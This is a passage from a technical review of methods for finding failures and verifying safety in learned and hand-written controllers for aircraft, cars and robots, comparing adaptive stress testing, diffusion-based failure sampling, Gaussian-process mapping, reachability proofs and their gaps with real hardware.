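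When none of these methods is practical, researchers use a large random sample of failures in place of the full set. Such a sample can miss rare types of failure. A type that makes up 0.3 per cent of the failure probability has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 failures.

### Why AST can have low recall

AST looks for the most likely failure, so even a perfect search may return only one type of failure. In the toy loop, an aircraft-like system that starts on the centre line can fail as easily to the left as to the right. A perfect optimiser would return one of the two, and more computing time wouldn't make it look for the other. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) makes the same criticism of any failure search that settles on a single type.

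Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured how much of a known set of failures trained search methods find. They first collected 1,000 failures of each system by random simulation. For a lunar lander, this took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then drew 1,000 runs from each search method and calculated its coverage, the share of known failures with at least one generated run nearby. A run counts as nearby if it is no further from the known failure than that failure's fifth-nearest neighbor among the other known failures.

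A perfect sampler would score about 0.97 on this measure, because a known failure counts as missed if its five nearest neighbours all come from the known set. With equal numbers of known and generated failures from the same distribution, this happens with a probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3 per cent.

Delecki and colleagues compared their own method, DiFS, with AST, which used reinforcement learning, and the cross-entropy method. The last of these repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the runs closest to failure and draws new runs from it. Each method used the same number of simulations.

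| System | Method | Share of generated runs that fail | Coverage of known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.667 | 0.876 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0 | – |
| Lunar lander | AST | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | DiFS | 0.687 | 0.981 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Cross-entropy | 0.424 | 0.341 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | AST | 0.410 | 0.002 |

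On the lander, AST produced failures more reliably than the other methods but came close to only about 31 of the 1,000 known failures. On the F-16, it came close to about two known failures, and its share of failing runs varied widely between the five repetitions. The published spread is what would result if nearly all runs failed in two repetitions and almost none failed in the other three.

These scores cover only runs drawn after training, so they leave out any other failures AST found while learning. A tester can also restart AST from many states, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100 aircraft encounters. The low scores therefore describe one trained AST agent, not everything a tester could find with AST. None of the controllers in this study is a neural network.

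### Sampling from all the failures

DiFS aims to generate failures in proportion to how often they occur. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of its training data. Here, the examples are sequences of disturbances.

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record how close each run came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that the closest runs meet (the closest 30 per cent for the F-16 and half for the other systems).
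3. Train the diffusion model on those runs, and include each run's distance from failure as an input.
4. Ask the model for sequences that come closer to failure, simulate them and add the results to the data.
5. Lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure.

Training on a range of distances lets the model learn before it has seen many failures. The lander search used 100,000 simulations, compared with two billion for the random sample.

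In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to work from any start state. They tested a car that follows a fixed driving policy to cross an intersection, with noise in its measurements of another car's position and speed. They trained a separate model for each direction the other car could come from. Collecting the known failures took three weeks on a computer cluster.

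| Other car arrives from | Random runs | Known failures | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage | Share of diffusion runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 0.80 | no failures found | 21.3% |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.9% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe the coverage as high in every case, but in the western case more than half of the known failures had no generated failure nearby. Runs from the diffusion model were about 150,000 times as likely to fail as random runs in the southern case, but only about six times as likely in the northern case.

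A few of the failures missed in the southern case came from odd steering after the cars had collided. They count as misses under the measure, although they are of little use to a designer trying to prevent a collision.

Coverage in both studies is closer to recall by probability than to recall by type, because common failures make up most of the random sample. In the example with two failure types, about five of every 1,000 known failures would be of the rare type. Missing all five would lower a search's coverage by only half a percentage point.

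### Mapping the unsafe region

Part-X and Bayesian safety validation are methods for mapping where failures lie. Both use Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a result at untested points and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the space of possible tests into boxes and fits a separate model to each one. If the model predicts with enough confidence that the whole box is safe or unsafe, Part-X labels it. Otherwise, it splits the box and runs more tests. Separate models help where the test result changes abruptly.

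Part-X was tested on the F-16 system with three variable start angles. At a start altitude of 2,300 feet, its estimate of the unsafe region's volume was only about 1 per cent higher than the estimate from uniform random sampling. But similar volumes don't establish recall, because two regions of the same size can lie in different places.

At 2,338 feet, the estimated unsafe volume was more than 100 times smaller. Part-X found at least one failure in 35 of 50 repetitions, each limited to 5,000 simulations. Uniform sampling, with 5,000 simulations per repetition, found at least one in 15 of 50. These counts include any repetition that found a single failure, which is much easier than finding most of the unsafe region.

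*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits one model to the whole space and tests in turn where the model is most uncertain, along the predicted edge of the unsafe region, and at likely points inside it.

On three artificial two-dimensional problems with known unsafe regions, the maps built from 999 tests matched the true ones on 99.98, 100 and 99.84 per cent of the space. These figures include the safe points, so they can be high even when recall is poor. If only 5 per cent of the space is unsafe, a map that marks everything as safe is 95 per cent accurate.

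The published figures are enough to calculate a lower limit on recall. In the problem with 99.84 per cent agreement, roughly 4.4 per cent of the space is unsafe. Even if all the errors were missed failures, the map would contain about 1 − 0.16/4.4 = 96 per cent of the unsafe volume. The same kind of model fitted to uniform random points had 98.71 per cent agreement, which guarantees a recall of only about 71 per cent. A difference of about one percentage point in agreement can therefore correspond to a large difference in recall.

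Moss and colleagues also tried each kind of test on its own, with 90 tests on a problem with two separate unsafe squares. Testing only inside the predicted unsafe region found the most failures, in 71 per cent of tests. But as with AST, a high proportion of failing tests didn't mean good coverage, and the resulting map was only 96.0 per cent accurate, compared with 98.0 per cent for testing only where the model was uncertain.

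They then applied the full method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and found 571 failures in 999 tests. Random sampling would have found about six. However, each test is a single image, so this isn't a closed-loop result, and nobody knows the network's full unsafe set. Since they varied only the glide slope and the distance to the runway, testing the network on a dense grid of those two values could map that set. A 500 by 500 grid would need 250,000 images, a quarter of the number that Chakraborty and Bansal rendered for their taxiing map.

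### Measuring recall on a learned controller

None of these studies measures how much of a learned controller's exact closed-loop unsafe set a guided search finds. Lin and colleagues came close with their rover, but they compared their worst-case analysis only with random sampling.

Cai and colleagues' braking system would be a practical place to start. At 5 control steps per second, the number of unsafe cells is known to be between 3,617 and 3,965, so a search that found failures in 3,000 of them would have found 76 to 83 per cent of the unsafe cells. At 20 steps per second, many more cells are undecided, so the same result would mean anywhere from 41 to 87 per cent.

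An experiment could work as follows:

1. Fix the controller, equations, start states, permitted disturbances and horizon. For the braking system, the search would have to use the same generated images as the verifier.
2. Split the undecided cells further until they are few compared with the unsafe ones.
3. Group the unsafe cells into failure types before any search begins, for example by whether they are connected and what the controller does wrong.
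4. Run uniform sampling, AST with restarts, Part-X, Bayesian safety validation and DiFS with the same numbers of simulations, and repeat each search many times.
5. Replay every failure found at any point in the search, and calculate recall by volume, probability and type as the number of simulations grows.

Braking would be a fairly easy test, because more than a third of the cells are unsafe. The rounded ACAS Xu networks would be harder, particularly in different-altitude encounters with the ownship flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Bak and Tran's random simulations found no collisions there, but their backward analysis found some. Someone would first have to run that analysis to completion.

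## What if the verified model and the test simulator disagree?

A verifier works with simplified equations, while a stress test can run a detailed simulator, so the two may give opposite verdicts on the same controller. Either verdict could be misleading, because the real system may leave the set of states the verifier computed, or a simulated crash may be an artefact of the simulator. Suppose a simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and rounds speeds to the nearest 0.1 metres per second. A simulated car that brakes at less than 0.5 metres per second squared never slows down, because the rounding cancels each step's change in speed.

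A simulator may also contradict its own specification. Prebet and colleagues found such inconsistencies in their highway task and call the mismatch a "model-to-simulation gap". They tried to fix them and still found many counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the training environment.

### Where the models differ

Formal verification often uses idealised dynamics. For instance, Bak and Tran assumed that an aircraft follows every ACAS Xu advisory exactly and at once. When such an assumption favours the controller, a collision found despite it is more convincing, but a safety proof that relies on it is less convincing.

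Checking only at discrete times, which weakened Bak and Tran's proof, can also hide failures in a simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) compared time steps of 0.5 and 0.1 seconds in a test where a car approaches a pedestrian at 11.2 metres per second. With the longer step, the car moves 5.6 metres per step, more than the length of most cars, so a simulator that checks only at each step could miss a collision.

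Sensor models tend to leave out faults. For example, a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, can miss a wall if the beam bounces off a shiny surface.

Surrogate images cause a similar problem, as in the TaxiNet proof, where the generator's low recall leaves many real images uncovered. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether such generator networks are valid substitutes for the real environment (*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*).

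### The racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to verify a set of neural controllers and then ran them on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to take a right-angled turn in a hallway. The car runs at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and the network sets the steering angle from lidar readings ten times a second.

Their model of the car has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. They modelled the lidar geometrically, computing the distance along each ray from the car's position and the known walls. They trained twelve networks on this model with 21 lidar rays, six with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and six with a later one, TD3.

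They then used Verisig to try to prove that the car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take the turn. To limit slack, they split the 20-centimetre range of start states into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide. Where the proof failed, they used pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks. Four others had no proof after ten hours on the smallest pieces, and the software crashed on the last one. Each successful proof took between 42 and 115 processor-hours, only about a tenth of which went on the network itself. The lidar model was harder than the network because a ray that could hit either of two walls creates separate cases. With 41 rays, the proof for one network was complete except for two of its 100 pieces, which hadn't finished after 24 hours. No proof succeeded with 61 rays, and the car's actual lidar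 has 1,081.

The physical hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but it also had reflective surfaces. When a lidar ray bounces off one, the reading looks as if there were no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. The table adds up their published results.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, unmodified hallway |
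|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, verified networks still crashed in six of 70 runs, although the proof guarantees a clearance of 30 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to remaining lidar faults. They describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, but networks without a proof avoided crashing in 90 per cent of runs there, compared with 91 per cent for verified networks.

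In the unmodified hallway, two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. How hard a network was to verify may have predicted crashes better than whether it was verified. The five networks that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre pieces crashed in only five of 50 runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to changes in its input. But the five networks that crashed less were all trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

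Ivanov and colleagues then reproduced the failures in simulation for four of the networks by removing five random rays near the turn.

| Network | Proof | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe real runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, first network | Yes | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, second network | No | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, first network | Yes | 75% | 9 of 10 |
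| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, first network | Yes | 83% | 9 of 10 |

A stress test would therefore have exposed the weakness if its disturbance model had included missing rays. A sound verifier that modeled the same faults could not have proved these networks safe. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network that could handle missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

### Hardware tests in 2026

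Some recent tests found a smaller gap between simulation and hardware. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled Jackal robot made 500 runs in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. It completed its task in 90.0 per cent of these runs, compared with 98.3 per cent in simulation, but the safety rate hardly changed (99.2 and 99.1 per cent).

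*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot with a separate safety module that has its own lidar input. Verification certified 77.1 per cent of the module's input range as safe, and a protective shield intervened in 7.8 per cent of steps on the physical robot. According to the paper, the guarantee holds on hardware as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. Calibration may not be enough, though, because even a well-calibrated lidar can miss a reflective wall.

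Another approach is to add noise to the simulator. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) trains very small networks for CartPole and a quadrotor with random errors of about 5 per cent in the sensor readings and 1 per cent in the motor commands. It then uses random simulation to show, with a chosen confidence, that the failure probability is below a chosen limit. The paper reports that the policies worked on the physical systems without further training. However, the simulated errors are independent from one step to the next, while a reflective wall can block the same lidar rays for many steps in a row.

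### Adding a measured error to the model

Conformance checking tests whether a model's reachable sets contain the measured behaviour of the real system. If they don't, engineers can add an error term to the model and enlarge it until the sets contain the measurements. The proof then applies to the real system again, but it covers fewer start states.

The toy loop from the first section shows both effects. The verified model is its equation, s′ = s/2 + x, which is safe at every horizon if the disturbance x stays between −0.9 and 0.9. If the real controller is slightly weaker, the real loop might be s′ = 0.55s + x. Starting from 1, with every disturbance at 0.9, the state then goes to 1.45, 1.70, 1.83 and 1.91. It passes the limit of 1.9 at the fourth step, even though the proof about the model is correct.

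The model's prediction is wrong by 0.05s, which is at most 0.095 while the state is within the limit. An engineer who measured this could add an error of up to 0.1 to each step of the model. The disturbance and the error can then push the state by up to 1 in total, and the verifier gets these results for starts between −1 and 1 over four steps:

| Error added to the model | Starts proved safe | Unproved share of starts | Valid for the real loop? |
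|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | 0% | No |
| Up to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 60% | Yes |
| Up to 0.12 | None | 100% | Nothing proved |
| Up to 0.05 times the distance from the line | −0.907 to 0.907 | 9.3% | Yes |

In the real loop, only starts more than 0.907 from the line can fail. With an error bound of 0.1, about 85 per cent of the unproved region is therefore safe. If the error bound depends on the state, the proof covers these safe starts too.

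Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the idea to a car's brakes on a test bench:

1. They fitted an ordinary model to the measurements.
2. They added an unknown but bounded error at six places in the model, such as the pressure response and the measured braking torque.
3. They used linear programming to find bounds that keep every measurement inside the reachable sets while making those sets as small as possible.

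They used six brake tests that varied the temperature and included wet and corroded discs. The resulting sets also contained the measurements from two further tests. For a new test of the same kind, the average probability that all measurements stay inside the sets is at least

1 − p/(n + 1),

where p is the number of bounds fitted and n is the number of tests. With six bounds and six tests, this guarantees only 14 per cent. A 95 per cent guarantee would need 119 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee requires far more data than they had.

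Lützow and colleagues then doubled the gain of the pressure controller. The pressure in the real brakes rose faster and was partly outside the model's predicted sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Updating the bounds to cover the new test increased the bound on the pressure response by about a third and almost tripled the bound on the torque error. Any safety proof would then have to account for these larger errors, and one new test is too few for a statistical guarantee about the changed system.

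They also modelled the hydraulic unit as a black box, using a small neural network trained to predict its pressure, with error bounds added. They could then join this to a separate model of the friction between pad and disc. The combined model still contained all the measurements, but its sets were wider than those of the model based on the physics of the whole brake. The two parts have a total of 21 bounds, so the formula gives no guarantee with the eight tests used here.

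Earlier work used the same principle for controller design. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, estimated an error bound that holds with a minimum probability and added it to the model before verification. They demonstrated the procedure on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a robotics testbed. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) measures the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, assuming that the simulator is close to reality. The same measurement could help explain why a proof and a stress test disagree, because it would show whether the simulator behaves in ways the verifier's model doesn't allow.

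### Bounding the perception error

Measured errors can also replace a model of the camera or lidar. Geng and colleagues treat a perception network's output as the true value plus an error, and use conformal prediction to bound that error over a whole run. In the simplest version, they record the largest error in each of N runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 95 per cent confidence, the bound is the value at position 0.95(N + 1), rounded up. With 1,500 runs, this is the 1,426th value.

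If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error stays within the bound at every step with at least 95 per cent probability. A reachable set that allows for all such errors then contains the whole run with at least the same probability. The error limits that Lin and colleagues used for TaxiNet covered a share of individual images rather than whole runs.

Perception errors often depend on the state, as in the last row of the toy-loop table. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. The regions share the 5 per cent allowance for failure, so five regions could have 1 per cent each. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries to keep the bounds tight, particularly in regions the system visits often. Geng and colleagues say the bounds in their earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic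 Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), were too conservative for the method to scale well.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on a MountainCar controller that Verisig had verified assuming perfect measurements. A second network estimated the car's position from images, which they blurred to imitate poor conditions. The table compares their bounds with the best result from an earlier method, whose bound depends on the time step. Narrower sets are better. "Coverage" is the share of 2,000 test runs whose errors stayed within the bounds.

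| Error bounds | Total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps | Coverage | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |

Seven regions made the sets 21 per cent narrower than the time-based bounds, but verification took about five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verifier has to follow each part separately.

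Geng and colleagues also analysed the racing car with a different controller. A network and a filter estimate the car's position from 21 lidar rays, and a simple rule then steers fully left or fully right. With at least 95 per cent confidence, the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. The time-based bounds gave a distance of about 20 centimetres.

To keep the calculation manageable, the verifier merged similar reachable sets whenever there were more than 300. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the verification time from 212 to 49 hours, but also reduced the guaranteed clearance to 9 centimetres. The car behaves the same in both cases, so the difference in clearance comes entirely from the looser approximation.

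The guarantee would not cover a hallway with missing lidar rays unless the measured runs included such faults at a representative rate.

### Moving failures to a more accurate simulator

A detailed simulator may be too slow for the thousands of runs that AST often needs. Koren and colleagues therefore search for a failure in a cheap simulator first and then adapt it to an accurate one:

1. Run AST in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
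2. Translate the disturbances for the accurate simulator, for example by repeating each half-second disturbance five times at steps of 0.1 seconds.
3. Start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of the translated run, and train a search agent to cause a failure from there. The agent can depart from the original disturbances.
4. Move the starting point four steps earlier each time the agent finds a failure, until it reaches the beginning of the run.
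5. If the agent finds no failure from five starting points in a row, reject the original failure as spurious.

The test scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The table shows the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure. In the last column, the search agent started with what it had learned in the simulator that takes less compute.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, AST alone | Accurate steps, adapted failure | Accurate steps, adapted failure and pretrained agent |
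|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No detailed lidar perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

Adapting a failure reduced the number of accurate simulation steps in every case, by 56 to 95 per cent when no pretrained agent was used. But the fast search adds steps of its own. In the case without a filter, it took 112,000 fast steps to save about 42,000 accurate ones, so the method saves time only if an accurate step takes at least 2.7 times as long as a fast one.

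Industrial simulators easily meet that condition. Koren and colleagues also found a failure in NVIDIA's DriveSim after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that AST alone needed in two of the other tests would take more than four days.

The car in these tests follows a hand-written driving rule, so the results don't show how well the method works on learned controllers. Koren and colleagues also report no example of a spurious failure that the method rejected. A rejection would not prove that the failure is impossible in the accurate simulator. In some other trials, a pretrained agent found no failure where an untrained one did, so Koren and colleagues recommend trying both.

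The method can also make some failures harder to find. Koren and colleagues warn that the accurate simulator may have failures with no close counterpart in the simpler one, and that starting from the simpler simulator's failures steers the search away from them. If the simpler simulator leaves out lidar reflections, for example, it provides no starting point for finding the kind of crash that Ivanov and colleagues saw in the hallway.

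## Can proven-safe regions shorten the search for failures?

If a verifier has proved that some start states and disturbances can't lead to a failure, a tester can leave them out and use the simulations on the rest. How much time this saves depends on how much of the test space the proof covers, how rare the failures are and how long the proof takes.

### Certify, discard, search

A combined method has five steps:

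1. Divide the start states and disturbances into regions.
2. Simulate a few runs from each region. If one fails, don't waste time trying to prove that region safe.
3. Run a sound verifier on the other regions and discard the ones it proves safe. Split the rest and try again while the budget allows.
4. Rank the remaining regions by estimated risk, for example by the smallest miss distance seen so far.
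5. Search them in that order.

A bad ranking only slows the search, which can still reach every remaining region. A wrong certificate is worse because the search never returns to a region it has discarded.

Suppose one random run in a million fails, and the verifier certifies 99 per cent of the test space. All the failures lie in the remaining 1 per cent, so a run drawn from there fails with probability

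10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.

The average number of runs needed to find a failure falls from a million to 10,000. In general, if a share r of the test space remains uncertified, the search is 1/r times as fast. Certifying half of the space only doubles the speed, while certifying 99.9 per cent makes the search 1,000 times as fast.

These shares have to be probabilities under the test distribution. If the verifier certifies 99 per cent of the volume but half of all test runs start in the other 1 per cent, the search is only twice as fast.

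A certificate also makes a search that finds no failures more informative. If about 30,000 random runs from the remaining 1 per cent produce no failures, the failure probability in that region is at most 10⁻⁴, with 95 per cent confidence. The failure probability of the whole system is then at most 10⁻⁶. Without the certificate, establishing that bound would take about three million runs without a failure.

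The toy loop from the first section shows why it helps to divide the disturbances as well as the start states. Starts within 0.4 of the centre line are safe for four steps. Discarding them removes 40 per cent of the starts, which makes the search only 1.7 times as fast.

Limits on the pushes help far more. The state before the fourth step is at most 1.875, and the controller halves it to at most 0.9375. The fourth push must therefore exceed 0.9625 to take the state past 1.9. By the same reasoning, the first three pushes must exceed 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925. Only about five runs in a million meet all these conditions on either side of the line. One in 120 of those fails, so a random search among them needs 120 runs on average, compared with about 25 million without pruning.

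### When the proof costs more than it saves

Let p be the failure probability of a random run and c the time it takes. Finding a failure takes c/p on average without pruning and cr/p with it, plus the time K for the proof. The proof therefore pays for itself if

K < c(1 − r)/p.

With 99 per cent of the space certified, the longest proof worth running is:

| Time per simulated run | One run in 100 fails | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
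|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11 days |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 69 days |

Pruning proven-safe regions is most useful when simulations are slow and failures are rare. Chakraborty and Bansal allowed six seconds for one taxiing run in X-Plane. If a guided search can find a failure in 1,000 runs without a proof, the proof can save at most the time those runs take. But a tester can reuse the proof as long as the controller, the model and the requirement stay the same.

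Verifiers have rarely certified 99 per cent of a learned controller's start states. Skipping the states they did certify would make a uniform search 2.2 times as fast for König and colleagues' MountainCar policies, 2.3 times as fast for Cai and colleagues' braking system at 10 control steps per second, and 10 times as fast for Clavière and colleagues' ACAS Xu encounters.

Failures were so common on MountainCar and in the braking system that a tester who wanted to find only one failure would not have needed the proof. Pruning proven-safe regions would help more when failures are as rare as they were for the CartPole tree, but the verifier couldn't complete its proof for that controller.

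### RampoNN: pruning the paths through a control program

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) prunes a search in this way, but its controllers are hand-written programs, and its neural network models the plant.

A control program with k branches can take kᴴ different sequences of branches in H steps. One of their two test systems, a car engine, has a controller with four branches, which gives about a million sequences in ten steps. The other is a water tank whose level must stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds. The method works as follows:

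1. Compute the lowest and highest command that each branch can produce.
2. Build a tree in which each node stands for a sequence of branches taken so far.
3. For each node, use the plant network to bound the states that can follow, and widen the bounds to allow for the network's error. A second network turns these states into bounds on the robustness, which is negative when a run breaks the requirement.
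4. If the lower bound is above zero, discard the node and everything below it. If the upper bound is below zero, mark the node as unsafe. Otherwise, expand it, but leave out branches that the computed states can't reach.
5. Use the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to search the sequences that remain for a concrete failure.

In a tree with four branches and ten steps, discarding a single node after the first step removes 262,144 sequences.

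Pruning works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore use networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. Such a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so bounds are easy to compute. For the smallest water-tank networks, the computed set was 88 per cent larger than the set found by sampling, compared with 324 per cent for a ReLU network. The ReLU networks' poorer fit to the plant may explain part of this difference.

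The bounds were looser for the engine. In the paper's text, the set for the largest Bernstein network is 19 per cent larger than the sampled set, but in its table the set is 1,900 per cent larger, or about 20 times the size.

Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three other methods over horizons of 2 to 10 steps, with a three-hour limit per run.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo without pruning | Timed out without finding failures deep in the tree |
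| The same pruning with ReLU networks | Discarded almost nothing, timed out and found no failures |
| Rampo, an earlier tree search without network reachability | Covered the whole tree but found only a few failures |
| RampoNN | Found the most failures, and was the only method to find the deep ones in the engine at ten steps |

They report an acceleration of up to 98.27 per cent. If this means 98.27 per cent less time, the search was up to about 58 times as fast. They don't say which baseline or horizon the figure refers to.

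They also used the tool to repair an engine controller. It found a speeding failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The programmer added a rule for speeds above 80, and after about a minute the tool found a new failure in the switch to that rule. A third version passed after 17 minutes. However, they list the same program for the engine benchmark, where they report failures at ten steps. They don't explain the difference, which could come from different start states or a different horizon.

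The pruning also relies on a bound on the plant network's error, which Tsujio and colleagues assume is known. They report the network's mean squared error, but the error can be large in a few states even when the average is small. If the true error exceeds the bound, the method may discard a sequence that really fails.

### A policy graph built from logged data

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, use a formal check to guide the search without discarding any regions. They first turn a reinforcement-learning policy into a small graph:

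1. Collect logged runs of the policy and group similar states into nodes.
2. Draw an edge wherever a run moves from one node to another, and estimate its probability from the data.
3. Train a "risk critic", a network that predicts future safety costs, and mark nodes with a high predicted risk as unsafe.
4. Use Storm, a program that computes probabilities in such graphs, to check whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe node, with at least a required probability.

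If Storm finds a violation, it returns a path through the graph. If it finds none, the search runs the policy from the logged states with the highest estimated risk. Disagreement among five other networks indicates how unfamiliar each state is, since they tend to disagree about states unlike those in the data. If a state is too familiar, the search alters it to make it less familiar.

A graph built this way can't prove that a region is safe. If a dangerous move occurs in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never appears in 1,000 logged runs. The graph then has no edge for the move, and Storm treats it as impossible. Le and colleagues therefore don't treat a clean result from Storm as proof of safety.

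The combined method is guaranteed to miss a violation with at most a chosen probability. But the guarantee assumes either that the graph covers every state the policy can reach, or that any unsafe run missing from the graph starts in a state already marked as high-risk. Logged data alone can't establish either condition.

The tests used two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulation of insulin dosing, with 100 search episodes each. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. In the dosing task, DRLFuzz, a competing tool, found the most violations, at 100, but those violations were much closer to the logged data.

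Le and colleagues then added a shield, a component that replaces risky actions with safer ones. Storm no longer found any violations, but the search still found 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Anyone who skipped the search because Storm found none would have missed them.

How the states are grouped also affects the result. With a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. The resulting groups matched the policy's actions less well.

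The search records one of these violations whenever the risk critic's prediction passes a threshold, so they are not concrete counterexamples. The search may also have altered the state into one that the policy would never reach. A replay from a permitted start state would settle both points. The ranking appears to come from the risk critic, which a search could use without Storm, so the experiments don't show how much the formal check contributed.

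A graph can support a proof if it is built from a known model instead of a sample. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the tool COOL-MC, which starts from the initial state, finds the policy's action in every reachable state and adds all the states that can follow. Storm then computes the failure probability for the whole system. For continuous states, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states using the model itself, which gives sound upper bounds on the failure probability.

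### Using a verifier to propose failures

A network verifier can also help to search a system that has no equations. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this with FlexiFal, one of the tools in the ARCH falsification category:

1. Simulate random runs of the system.
2. Train a network to predict the state at any time from the start state and the input signal.
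3. Ask a verifier for an input that makes the network predict an unsafe state.
4. Replay that input on the real system. If the run is safe, exclude the input and ask again.

In this method, the verifier can't certify anything about the system, because the network only approximates it. Even if the verifier proves that the network never predicts an unsafe state, the system may still reach one. But a failure confirmed by the replay is real, even if the network is inaccurate.

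An adversarial attack can replace the verifier in step 3. It changes an input step by step to push the network's output in a chosen direction. FlexiFal can also use a decision tree that predicts the robustness of a run. It finds the inputs for which the tree predicts a failure, or comes closest to predicting one, and simulates a random sample of them.

Kundu and colleagues tried each method ten times per problem, with a limit of one hour. For four problems, the table shows how many attempts succeeded and how long those took on average. The decision tree's times include data collection and training, while the network's training time is listed separately.

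| Problem | Random runs that fail | Network training | Network and attack | Network and verifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks, third requirement | 2.68% | 4.3 hours | 10 (63 s) | 10 (3.6 s) | 10 (1.9 s) |
| Oscillator, third requirement | 0.41% | 0.3 hours | 10 (72 s) | 6 (24 s) | 10 (1.3 s) |
| Navigation, first requirement | 0.003% | 3.6 hours | 5 (1,096 s) | Timed out | 10 (148 s) |
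| Cruise control | None in 2,000 | 0.5 hours | 10 (0.5 s) | 10 (1.8 s) | 10 (1.5 s) |

Training a network to find one failure in the two-tank system would waste time, because random testing would find one in about 37 runs on average. However, the network can be reused for other requirements on the same system. The cruise-control result is more impressive because 2,000 random runs produced no failures.

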